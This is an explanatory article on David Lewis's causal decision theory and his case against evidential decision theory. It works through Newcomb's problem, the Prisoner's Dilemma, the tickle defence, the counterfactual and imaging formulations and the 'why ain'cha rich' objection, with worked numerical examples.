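# David Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" (1981) and the case against evidential decision theory

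## Newcomb's problem and Lewis's argument against evidential decision theory

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the option with the best expected results, judged by what the agent believes depends causally on the choice. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave one of the theory's standard statements in *Causal Decision Theory*, a 1981 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. He argued against an older theory that doesn't mention causes, which he called noncausal decision theory and which is now usually called evidential decision theory (EDT). Its rule is to choose whichever option would be the best news. CDT and EDT very often agree, so Lewis built his case on a somewhat peculiar class of decisions where they don't. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

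### Value as news

CDT and EDT use the same basic concepts. An agent has *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. C(X) is the agent's credence in the proposition X, and C(X|Y), the credence in X given Y, is C(X and Y) divided by C(Y). A *world* is a complete way that things might be, and V(W) measures how good the agent takes the world W to be. An *option* is a proposition that the agent can make true by choosing. Lewis counts only the most detailed such propositions as options, so the options on any occasion are mutually exclusive and one of them comes true.

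An expected value is an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. In EDT, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the value of an option A is

V(A) = Σ C(W|A) V(W), summing over all worlds W.

Lewis pretends that there are only finitely many worlds, to keep the sums simple. The weights are the agent's credences conditional on the option A. Someone who learned that A was true would move to those credences, so V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. The agent can make any of the options true, and so gets to pick the news. Lewis put the appeal of the theory this way: "You make the news, so make the news you like best."

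This works well for ordinary decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. The reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. V reflects this without using any causal notions. The student's credence in passing is higher given that he studies than given that he doesn't, so V(study) is higher than V(not study) if passing matters enough to him. Jeffrey liked that the theory could do this with only credences and values.

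### Two boxes and a predictor

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

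| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick attached no percentage to the predictor, only "enormous confidence" on the agent's part, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out. But a number makes the conflict easy to see. Let value equal dollars, and let the agent have credence 0.99 that the forecast was right, whichever option the agent takes. Then

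V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore strongly prefers to take one box. But in each column of the table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more, whatever the predictor forecast. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, and it seems irrational to reject an option that does better in every case. Nozick, quoted in the web essay *Newcomb's Problem*, said that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is.

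### Lewis's argument

Dominance alone can't settle the matter, since the lazy student also argued from dominance. His argument fails because his choice affects whether he passes. Lewis's argument starts from the fact that the choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't affect what is in the boxes.

By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and the choice can't change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. One-boxing therefore costs the agent $1,000 either way. All the agent gets in return is strong evidence that the million is there, which is very good news but doesn't put the money in the box.

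This is why Lewis writes in the paper's opening paragraph that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He is objecting to managing news about matters outside the agent's control. When the student studies in order to be able to expect a pass, studying also helps bring the pass about, so Lewis's objection does not apply.

J. Dmitri Gallow, who is sympathetic to causal theories, later argued in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that this charge is too broad, because the error is only in managing the wrong kind of news. Gallow thinks it counts in an act's favour if performing it is a sign that the act is well placed to make things better, but not if it is only a sign that the world is already good in ways the agent can't influence. The million in the opaque box is news of the second kind, so Gallow's refinement doesn't change Lewis's verdict on Newcomb's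 problem.

In the section of the paper on Newcomb problems, Lewis drops the boxes and describes the whole class. An agent can take or leave some small good. The agent may also suffer a great evil, but is convinced that this in no way depends on the present choice. Should the agent take the good? Of course, says Lewis. Now add an earlier state, also beyond the agent's control, that tends to bring about both the taking of the good and the evil. Taking the good has become a bad sign. Lewis's answer doesn't change, because declining the good does nothing to remove the earlier state. It only keeps the bad news away, and to decline for that reason is to "play the ostrich". (Lewis stipulates that the dismay of hearing bad news is not a significant cost in its own right. If it were, paying to avoid it might be perfectly sensible.)

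A little algebra shows when EDT sides with the ostrich. Let G be the proposition that the agent takes the good and E the proposition that the agent suffers the evil. The good adds g to the value of a world and the evil subtracts e. Then

V(G) = g − e × C(E|G)

V(not-G) = −e × C(E|not-G)

and declining has the higher V exactly when

C(E|G) − C(E|not-G) > g/e.

The left side measures how much more probable the evil is given that the agent takes the good than given that the agent declines it. In Newcomb's problem the good is the $1,000 and the evil is not getting the million, so g/e is 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the left side is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, nearly a thousand times the required 0.001. Lewis wrote that a theory on which agents should decline the good in such a case "stands refuted".

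That is strong language for an argument whose central step is a judgement about a case. Someone who thinks that one-boxing is rational will not feel refuted, and will probably point out that one-boxers end up richer. Lewis granted at the start of the paper that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about the right choice. The argument does show where the two sides disagree. They can accept every number in the table and every credence, and still differ over whether a sign of a good outcome is a reason to act when it has no influence on that outcome.

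### Less fanciful cases

Lewis's inequality is a good reply to philosophers who declined to draw any lesson from a story about a near-infallible mind reader, because the difference between the two conditional credences can be tiny as long as it exceeds g/e.

Lewis's down-to-earth examples are medical. Suppose an agent enjoys eating eggs and believes that eggs do no harm, but also believes that a hidden disease makes people slightly more inclined to eat them. For illustration, let the pleasure of the eggs have a value of 1 and the disease a value of −100, and let the agent's credence in having the disease be 0.25 given eating and 0.20 given abstaining. Then V(eat) = 1 − 25 = −24 and V(abstain) = −20. Under EDT the agent abstains, although abstaining does nothing to prevent the disease.

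Two years before the 1981 paper, Lewis found Newcomb problems in ordinary social life in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose between a selfish act and a cooperative one. Each does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. Lewis restated the dilemma using the sums of money from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box. If a prisoner declines, the *other* prisoner receives $1,000,000. Each gets $1,000,000 if both decline and $1,000 if both take the thousand. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the prediction.

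Lewis likens a partner's choice to a prediction by removing inessential details from Newcomb's story. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* have been the basis for one. The best such process is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's situation and watches what it does. Replicas can range from an atom-for-atom duplicate to beads on an abacus. The most readily available is another person in the same predicament, which for a prisoner is the other prisoner.

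The partner will usually be a poor replica, and Lewis worked out how poor a replica can be. Take the agent's credence that the process gives the right answer if the agent takes the thousand, and the same credence if the agent declines it, and average the two. CDT and EDT conflict whenever this average is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value goes with money, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. (It is the inequality from the 1981 paper in another form.)

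The figure depends heavily on the size of the million, however. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, discusses a dilemma of Jeffrey's with more familiar stakes: −4 for each prisoner if both confess, −1 for each if neither does, and 0 for a lone confessor whose partner gets −10. With those payoffs, EDT favours staying silent only if a prisoner's credence that the partner will make the same choice is above 10/13, or about 0.77, which is high for a stranger. Lewis allowed for this in a footnote, where he says that if the partners are too unlike, or the thousand is worth too much relative to the million, the two theories agree that the prisoner should take the thousand. Prisoner's Dilemmas are, as he remarks, "deplorably common in real life", but CDT and EDT disagree about only a smaller group of them, mostly between people who have reason to think they are alike.

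Since the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in these cases, anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis, who two-boxed, held that a prisoner should take the thousand even if the partners are certain to decide alike.

### The tickle defence

Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells tried to show that EDT, properly applied, does not give the ostrich's advice. In the egg example, if the disease leads people to eat eggs, it presumably does so by giving them a craving, which the agent can *feel* (the "tickle"). An agent who notices the craving already has the evidence of disease that eating would otherwise provide. Credence in the disease might rise to 0.25, but it then stays at 0.25 whether or not the agent eats. Now V(eat) = −24 and V(abstain) = −25, so the follower of EDT eats the eggs. Knowledge of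 the craving is said to *screen off* the disease from the act.

There is no craving in Newcomb's problem, so Eells supplied a substitute. The predictor must have detected something in the agent that leads to the choice. Eells argued that in a rational agent, any such thing has to work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires therefore already knows everything the choice could reveal about the prediction. The agent's credence that the million is there is then the same on either option, so V(both boxes) exceeds V(one box) by exactly $1,000. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle".

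Lewis agreed that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem. But he replied that decision theory "should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational ...". Something besides beliefs and desires may sway a person's choice, or the person may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before acting. Such people learn something about themselves by choosing, so their act still gives them evidence, and EDT goes wrong. We can still reasonably ask what it would be rational for them to do.

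Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this standard is hard for any theory to meet. CDT needs credences about what causes what, and muddled agents may lack those too, so it makes more sense to compare the best version of each theory. The objection has some force, but it doesn't answer Lewis's point that an agent who has poor self-knowledge but understands the causal facts can follow CDT and take both boxes, while the same agent following EDT takes one. How much this matters depends on the agents. Benya Fallenstein, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, was uneasy about resting the case against EDT on a smoking version of the egg example, because an AI system would know its own utility function (the scale on which it ranks outcomes) and could take that knowledge into account.

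Even an agent with excellent self-knowledge has to acquire it, and Brian Skyrms, another early causal decision theorist, found a difficulty in that process. In his model, Huttegger explains, the agent begins undecided. One-boxing is still a strong sign of the million, so V favours one box and the agent leans that way. As the agent grows surer of the choice, making it provides less new evidence, and the gap between the two conditional credences narrows. When the gap falls to 0.001 (the thousand over the million again), V is equal for both options and the agent stops moving, almost sure of taking one box. An agent who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing, but many other starting points lead to the position where V is equal, and there EDT permits a choice that CDT forbids.

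Huttegger's repair is to deny that an agent should stop deliberating when the options have equal value. While any gap remains, the agent can still learn from introspection, so deliberation should continue and close the gap further. Two-boxing then comes to have the higher value, the deliberation reverses direction, and agents from almost every starting point become certain that they will take both boxes. The repair works for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that only credences, values and an endorsed decision rule determine the choice. It can fail for an agent who believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than introspection can reveal. Huttegger considers that an awkward position for anyone, including followers of CDT, who may then "choose correctly for the wrong reasons". The original puzzle can naturally be read as putting the agent in this position,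 because Lewis described Newcomb's predictor as able to detect the whole vast combination of earlier causes that would lead to the choice, and few people know that much about themselves.

I-know-myself reasoning cannot help evidential decision theory at all in a case due to Sobel. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for him to notice consciously, when and only when there is some to buy, and that he will go to the lobby only if the flash works on him. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Since he is nearly sure that there is none, he should stay in his seat. But his going would be strong evidence of popcorn, so going has the higher V. If he deliberates as Eells recommends, he notices that he is inclined to go, takes this as evidence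 of popcorn, and becomes more inclined to go. At the end he may be nearly certain that there is popcorn *whether or not he goes*. His going is then no longer evidence of popcorn, just as the tickle defence requires, but he still goes. The defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. Going to the lobby is better only if there is popcorn, and the man believes there is only because of how he deliberated.

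Jeffrey also tried changing the rule so that the agent makes only *ratifiable* decisions. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, it has at least as high a V as any other. This rule gives the causal answer in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. If a prisoner supposes that they have already decided to stay silent, their partner is probably silent too, and confessing then has a higher V, so silence is not ratifiable. But Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other as well. What the prisoner actually does is then evidence of what the partner does, even after the decision, and silence becomes the ratifiable choice. By 1983 Jeffrey had conceded that his rule did not handle every case.

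In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Brad Armendt noted that CDT, by comparison, needs no extra principle or screening procedure to avoid these counterexamples. Its weights are the agent's credences about what depends on the choice, and those credences do not shift with the news the choice would bring.

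## How Lewis's formula works and how it unites the causal theories

Lewis's own theory changes the weights in the formula for V. To state it he introduced the *dependency hypothesis*, a proposition that settles in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent depend causally on the present choice, and in what way. The agent is usually unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, but exactly one of them is, so they form what philosophers call a *partition*. Let K stand for a dependency hypothesis and AK for the proposition that A and K are both true. The causal expected utility of an option A is

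U(A) = Σ C(K) V(AK), summing over all dependency hypotheses K,

and a rational agent chooses an option whose U is at least as high as any other's. The news value V is a sum over the same hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ C(K|A) V(AK).

The values V(AK) are the same in both formulas. The only difference is that V uses the agent's credence in K conditional on the option, and U uses the agent's credence in K as it stands. Subtracting one from the other gives

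V(A) − U(A) = Σ [C(K|A) − C(K)] V(AK).

Every term on the right is zero if taking A would be no evidence about which K is true. When that holds for all the options, as it very often does, EDT and CDT rank them identically. (They can also agree when V and U differ, provided the differences don't change the order.)

Take the student who wonders whether to study. Three hypotheses matter to him: he passes only if he studies, he passes either way, or he fails either way. For illustration, let his credences in them be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let passing be worth 10 and studying cost 1. Then

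U(study) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7

U(not study) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

His argument that studying is wasted effort leaves out the first hypothesis, on which his passing depends on it.

In Newcomb's problem the agent is sure that the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so only two hypotheses get any credence: the million is there whichever option the agent takes, or it is missing either way. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there,

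U(one box) = $1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The expected utility of two-boxing is $1,000 higher whatever p is, even when the agent takes the predictor's reliability into account. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is certain of taking both boxes has p = 0.01, so U(both boxes) = $11,000, the same as V(both boxes). But U(one box) is $10,000, whereas V(one box) was $990,000. This agent expects not to get the million, and thinks that taking one box would only leave them $1,000 worse off.

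### Why the partition matters

Unlike V, U depends on the partition used to calculate it, and the wrong partition makes the formula useless. Suppose the partition has one proposition for each amount v that the actual world might be worth. Any option combined with the proposition that the world is worth v has value v. The sum becomes Σ C(the world is worth v) × v, which doesn't depend on the option, so every option gets the same score.

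A subtler mistake is to use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states, with unconditional credences of 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing then scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so one-boxing wins again. These are EDT's figures, although the calculation uses no conditional credences. The states are unsuitable because the agent's choice helps determine whether the prediction is right. If the million is there, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

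Dependency hypotheses avoid this because they describe the agent's influence over other things, and the agent has no influence over which of them is true. Lewis also assumed that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, since otherwise some V(AK) would be undefined and the rule would give no answer.

### Building the hypotheses from counterfactuals

Several causal theories existed by 1981, and Lewis thought their defenders "share one common idea" and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. He tried to show this by deriving the other theories from his own.

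The oldest is in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972 and published in 1980. Stalnaker had just discovered Newcomb's problem. He proposed to weight each outcome by the agent's credence in a *counterfactual*, a statement of the form "if A were the case, S would be the case", written A □→ S. On his theory of counterfactuals, that statement is true if S holds in the nearest possible world where A holds. The agent's choice doesn't affect the prediction, so the credence that the million would be there if the agent took one box is the same as the credence that it would be there if the agent took both. (Stalnaker also got to the ostrich first. Only an ostrich, he wrote, would treat mere evidence of a good state as a reason to act.)

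The letter gives a case where the new weights make a difference. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene inclines people to both smoking and cancer. To put numbers on it, suppose that on either hypothesis his credence in getting cancer is 0.2 if he smokes and 0.1 if he doesn't, and that smoking would not be evidence for one hypothesis over the other. EDT counts the whole difference of 0.1 against smoking. Stalnaker's proposal counts only the half that he attributes to causation, or 0.05.

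Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal in a 1978 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, they distinguished causal from evidential decision theory and used the letters U and V for the two kinds of expected utility. In Lewis's notation their formula is

U(A) = Σ C(A □→ S) V(AS), summing over all states S.

To recover it, Lewis built each dependency hypothesis out of counterfactuals. His example is a cat named Bruce. The agent can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, softly or not at all. A *full pattern* has one counterfactual for each option, specifying what Bruce would do. With three options and three possible results, there are 27 patterns. In one, the agent has full control over the purring, while in another Bruce stays silent whatever the agent does. Both contain the counterfactual "if I were to leave Bruce alone, he wouldn't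 purr", so only the whole pattern shows whether his purring depends on the agent.

Suppose that each dependency hypothesis K is a pattern of counterfactuals assigning a state to each option, and that the states describe everything the agent cares about apart from the option itself. Given A and K, the state S that K assigns to A is certain, so V(AK) equals V(AS). The credences in all the hypotheses that contain A □→ S add up to C(A □→ S), so Lewis's formula becomes Gibbard and Harper's.

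The derivation assumes that for every option there is a definite truth about what would happen. Lewis didn't believe this. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows why it matters with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who accepts loses $99 or $100. But if the coin is never tossed, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. An agent who thinks that "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false has zero credence in each. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the bet scores zero and accepting it counts as permissible.

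Lewis's remedy was to let the counterfactuals be about *chances*, meaning objective probabilities. Heads would have a chance of 0.5 even if it isn't true that the coin would land heads. For each option, a dependency hypothesis now contains a counterfactual giving the chances of all the states. An agent who knows the chances and has no better information should set credences to match them. The bet is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, and the agent should turn it down. Gibbard and Harper's theory is the special case in which all the chances are 0 or 1.

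### Skyrms and Sobel

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals. His states are full specifications of the factors outside the agent's influence at the time of the decision. He calculated an option's expected value under each specification, then averaged the results, weighting them by the agent's unconditional credences. This is Lewis's formula with a different description of K, so any difference between the two theories depends on what counts as a factor.

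Lewis distinguished a narrow and a broad reading of Skyrms's "factors". On the narrow reading, factors are particular conditions, such as a brain lesion that causes disease. But an agent may be unsure whether the lesion is partly within their influence, so it isn't clear whether to count it as a fixed factor. If we leave it out, an act that is merely a sign of the lesion can again look harmful. On the broad reading, factors also include the facts about what influences what, which the agent can't influence. Skyrms's specifications then include Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Lewis thought Skyrms intended the broad reading.

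The version that uses *imaging*, a way of shifting probability from world to world, is usually associated with J. Howard Sobel. Imaging on an option moves the probability of each world where the agent doesn't take it to the nearest world, or worlds, where the agent does. Conditioning instead discards the worlds where the agent doesn't take the option and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 in each option and 0.99 in the predictor's being right.

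| World | Credence now | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, no million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, no million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

If the agent takes one box and the million is there, then the million is still there in the nearest world where the agent takes both. Imaging on two-boxing therefore leaves the credence in the million at 0.5, while conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.01. With the imaged credences, two-boxing has an expected value of $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

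Lewis could derive imaged credences from dependency hypotheses by taking the credence in a proposition conditional on A and K and averaging it over the hypotheses, weighted by C(K). Expected value computed with these imaged credences equals U. To derive dependency hypotheses from imaging, he grouped together worlds whose probability shifts in the same way on every option, and suggested that these groups were the dependency hypotheses.

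Włodzimierz Rabinowicz found a mistake in that suggestion, which Lewis acknowledged in a 1986 postscript. Lewis had defined dependency hypotheses as covering only how the things the agent cares about depend on the agent's actions, but worlds that shift alike must agree about how everything depends on those actions. Lewis replied that the mistake was harmless because he could have used these fuller hypotheses all along.

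Rabinowicz's other criticism seemed more serious. He proved that three things Lewis seemed to accept cannot all be true: that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, that imaging sometimes spreads a world's probability over several worlds, and that imaging on an option doesn't move a world's probability if the agent already takes that option there. Suppose nobody tosses a coin in some world, and imaging on a toss splits that world's probability between heads and tails. By the first assumption, there is another world with the same dependency hypothesis where the coin is tossed. Because the two worlds share a dependency hypothesis, imaging on a toss must split the second world's probability in the same way, but under the third assumption that probability must stay where it is.

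Lewis replied that he had never accepted the third assumption. He accepted a similar principle about counterfactuals, that where A is true, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if and only if B is true. So in a world where the coin lands heads, it is true that it would land heads if someone tossed it, but imaging on the toss still divides the probability equally between heads and tails. That seems right for a decision, since an agent choosing whether to toss should consider both results. But it means that the image can't be derived directly from the true counterfactuals about how the coin would land. Sobel used the same imaging functions for counterfactuals and for decisions, so this reply would be harder for him to make.

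### The tentative half of the theory

Lewis's main thesis is that an agent should maximise U, calculated with dependency hypotheses. He proposed "much more tentatively" that dependency hypotheses are exactly the full patterns of counterfactuals about chances, and he assumed this "not without misgivings". He doesn't explain the misgivings clearly, but Gallow thinks the most likely worry is that sometimes there may be no definite chance that an outcome *would* have had, just as there may be no definite way that an untossed coin would have landed.

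James Joyce argued in a 1999 book on causal decision theory that this does happen. Suppose someone had one more child than they ever actually have. In his view, the chance that this child would grow up to be a dentist has no value, because the actual facts don't make any figure reasonable. He therefore preferred Sobel's approach, in which imaged credences need not come from counterfactual chances.

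Joyce still required an imaged credence to respect whatever chances there are. The credence in an outcome must be at least its expected counterfactual chance, and at most one minus the expected counterfactual chance of its not happening. In the dentist example, no statement of the form "the chance would be x" is true, so both expected chances are zero. Joyce's theory can represent an agent who has an opinion here, but this requirement allows any credence from 0 to 1.

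The objection is a good one against Lewis's tentative thesis, but it doesn't refute his main thesis. A maximally specific proposition about causal dependence might include the fact that some chances are indefinite, and V(AK) needs only the agent's conditional credences. Lewis had expected that his theory and Sobel's might diverge here, and wrote "let us cross that bridge if we come to it". His caution also lets philosophers who disagree about what causation is put their own accounts into K and still maximise U.

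Armendt fairly describes the versions of causal decision theory by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel as very much alike in spirit, with philosophically significant differences. Those differences don't affect what the theories recommend in Newcomb's problem.

### Two readings of "if I had taken one box"

All of this depends on reading the counterfactuals in a particular way. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, and that someone has taken both boxes and walked away with $1,000. Two things seem true to say about them, depending on how one hears the sentence:

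- If they had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and they would have got the million.
- If they had taken one box, the opaque box would still have been empty, and they would have got nothing.

The first is a *backtracking* counterfactual, which lets the past differ to fit the supposed act. Lewis excluded such counterfactuals from dependency hypotheses, and the example of Bruce the cat shows why. Suppose the agent is convinced that stroking has no influence on purring, but would stroke Bruce only when in a mood that makes him purr by emotional telepathy. In one sense, Bruce would purr if the agent stroked him, but that is plainly not the sense that matters to someone who wants to make a cat purr.

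If backtracking is allowed, Gibbard and Harper's formula favours one box. The agent's credence that the million would be there if they took one box is then about 0.99, and their credence that it would be there if they took both is about 0.01. The expected values are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in EDT. The philosopher Terence Horgan defended one-boxing this way in 1981, arguing that an agent who is confident in the predictor should compare the worlds where the prediction is right, in which one-boxers get the million.

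So the counterfactual formula cannot settle Newcomb's problem without a reason for preferring one of the readings. Lewis believed he could pick out the causal counterfactuals without mentioning causation, and if he was right, his account of dependence isn't circular. But Horgan could accept that account and still ask why an agent should decide by it. The answer must be that the choice can't alter the contents of the box, which is the premise of Lewis's original argument. So although two-boxers will find this reason sufficient, translating the argument into counterfactuals gives them no extra support.

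The formula would also collapse into EDT, and lose CDT's distinctive advice, if an agent scored each option using the credences they would have after taking it. Fusco observes in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that once agents update on their own act, their credence in what would happen if they performed it becomes their ordinary conditional credence. For example, an agent who learns that they are taking both boxes gives credence 0.01 to the million's being there if they take both. Lewis's formula avoids the collapse by using the agent's present credences for every option. As Stalnaker's letter illustrates, after taking both boxes it is rational to bet that the million isn't there, but that is no reason to wish one had taken only one.

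### Is the theory causal or counterfactual?

Brian Hedden argues that "causal decision theory" is the wrong name, since most versions rely on counterfactuals, and that some versions are also the wrong theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden defends evaluating an act by the outcomes that would probably obtain if one performed it, and distinguishes this from asking what the act would *cause*.

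Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw too, your rock will knock theirs aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, but you shouldn't throw, because the window will break anyway and you would waste the effort. Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT gives this answer, but he objects that the answer doesn't fit the idea of choosing acts for the good results they cause.

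Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. Your throw would be *a cause* of the breaking, and you would be to blame for it. But whether you throw makes no difference to whether the window breaks, so you have no *influence* over whether it breaks. Dependency hypotheses concern influence. Gallow concedes that Lewis sometimes wrote loosely, including in the paper's opening sentence, where he refers to what will "most tend to cause good results".

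Hedden's next case is a person who enjoys walks and has time for one before dinner. The walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counted only an act's effects would leave out the benefit of walking. Lewis's formula includes it, because V(AK) is the value of the option together with the hypothesis. In Gallow's worked version, dinner will end with cake or jello whatever the person does, and the person has credence 0.5 in each. Walking is worth 4 if there is cake and 2 if there is jello, while staying home is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. So U is 3 for walking and 1 for staying home.

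Gallow has the stronger argument about Lewis, but his claim is less secure when applied to every founder of the theory. According to the web essay *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, a definition that Sobel gave in the later 1980s seems to count only the causal consequences of an act, which is much closer to the view Hedden criticizes. The rest of the dispute is largely about terminology. Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula, and his only objection to Joyce is that Joyce shouldn't call himself a causal decision theorist. The two sides do disagree about the chances Lewis relies on, since Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts there is a fact about how an untossed coin would land should also doubt that there is always a precise chance. They also disagree about bets on whether the laws of nature already determine what the agent will do. Even philosophers who accept Lewis's formula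 differ over which counterfactuals are true in these cases.

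## Three objections to Lewis's theory and the replies

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers have long taunted their opponents by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

### The argument from riches

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were empty before they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational choice causes the reward.

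Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept at least the principle behind this reply, that a good enough predictor could enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. If so, the taunt would prove nothing for either side. To test the principle, he imagined that the predictor announces a new rule. It will leave the million only for people it expects to make the *V-irrational* choice, meaning the option with the lower V. If the two options tie, it leaves nothing.

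Let M be the proposition that the million is there. V(one box) is $1,000,000 × C(M|one box), and V(both boxes) is $1,000,000 × C(M|both boxes) + $1,000. So V(one box) is higher exactly when C(M|one box) exceeds C(M|both boxes) by more than 0.001.

- If it is smaller, one-boxing is V-irrational, so the million is for one-boxers. An agent who trusts the predictor then has C(M|one box) near 1 and C(M|both boxes) near 0, which makes C(M|one box) the larger.
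- If they are equal, neither choice is V-irrational and the predictor leaves no million. Both credences in M are then 0, so they can't differ by 0.001.
- If it is larger, two-boxing is V-irrational and the million is for two-boxers. But then C(M|one box) is near 0 and C(M|both boxes) near 1, which makes C(M|one box) the smaller.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the new problem is impossible. When the predictor convincingly promises to reward a choice, the promise gives that choice the higher V.

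Lewis considered one way to avoid the contradiction in the first case. If the agent is already certain of taking both boxes because that is the V-rational thing to do, then the agent's credence in one-boxing is zero and C(M|one box) is undefined. Lewis replied that someone who is certain what they will do has stopped deliberating.

Lewis regretfully concluded that the dispute is a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing. One-boxers can consistently disagree, since on their view nobody can foresee that the irrational choice will pay so well. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one.

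Wells tries to break the standoff in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He first asks when wealth is evidence of good decisions. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed one-boxer will get much richer than a green-eyed two-boxer, but only because of better opportunities. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor is unfair in the same way, since it favours people with whatever brain feature goes with one-boxing. He wants a game where everyone has the same opportunities and the two theories still disagree.

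In his game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying seems to bring no benefit. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether it is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

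Suppose a follower of EDT looks and the light is on. Paying for the box would be a sign that the predictor foresaw the payment, in which case the light can be on only if the check is there. With a 99% reliable predictor, V is about $2,900 for paying and $2,700 for taking the box for free. If the light is off, the figures are about −$3,700 and −$3,900. So followers of EDT who look will always pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. Because followers of EDT know this about themselves, they pay the fee to avoid looking and then take the box for free, which costs them $1,000 on average. Followers of CDT look, take the box for free whatever they see, and gain $1,000 on average.

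This doesn't contradict Lewis's proof, because the predictor never sets aside a fortune for any one choice. One might reply that followers of EDT only need a way to commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, and they still do better.

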